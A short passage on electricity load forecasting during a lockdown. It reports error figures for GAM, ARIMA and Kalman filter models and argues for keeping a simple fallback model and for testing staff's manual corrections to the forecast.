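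The evidence for keeping a simple fallback model is mixed. Obst and colleagues tested a version of the GAM that treated every day as a Saturday. In the first month of the lockdown its error was 6.09%, worse than the ordinary GAM's. But it forecast too little load while the other models forecast too much, and adding it to the weighted combination reduced the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. In the following weeks, it made the combination slightly worse. ARIMA, used alone, had a higher error than the GAM in all three periods. A simple model is still worth running, because it keeps working when a weather feed or another input fails, and a large gap between it and the main model is a reason to check the forecast.

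People knew about the lockdown before its effects appeared in meter data. Specifying the break in the Kalman filter cut its error in the first month from 4.81% to 2.79%, with no new type of data. This is good evidence for letting staff flag such changes to a model, but weaker evidence for letting them alter the forecast itself, since Obst and colleagues don't report how accurate the experts' corrections were. An operator can test its own staff's corrections by saving the forecast from before each one and scoring both versions against the actual load.
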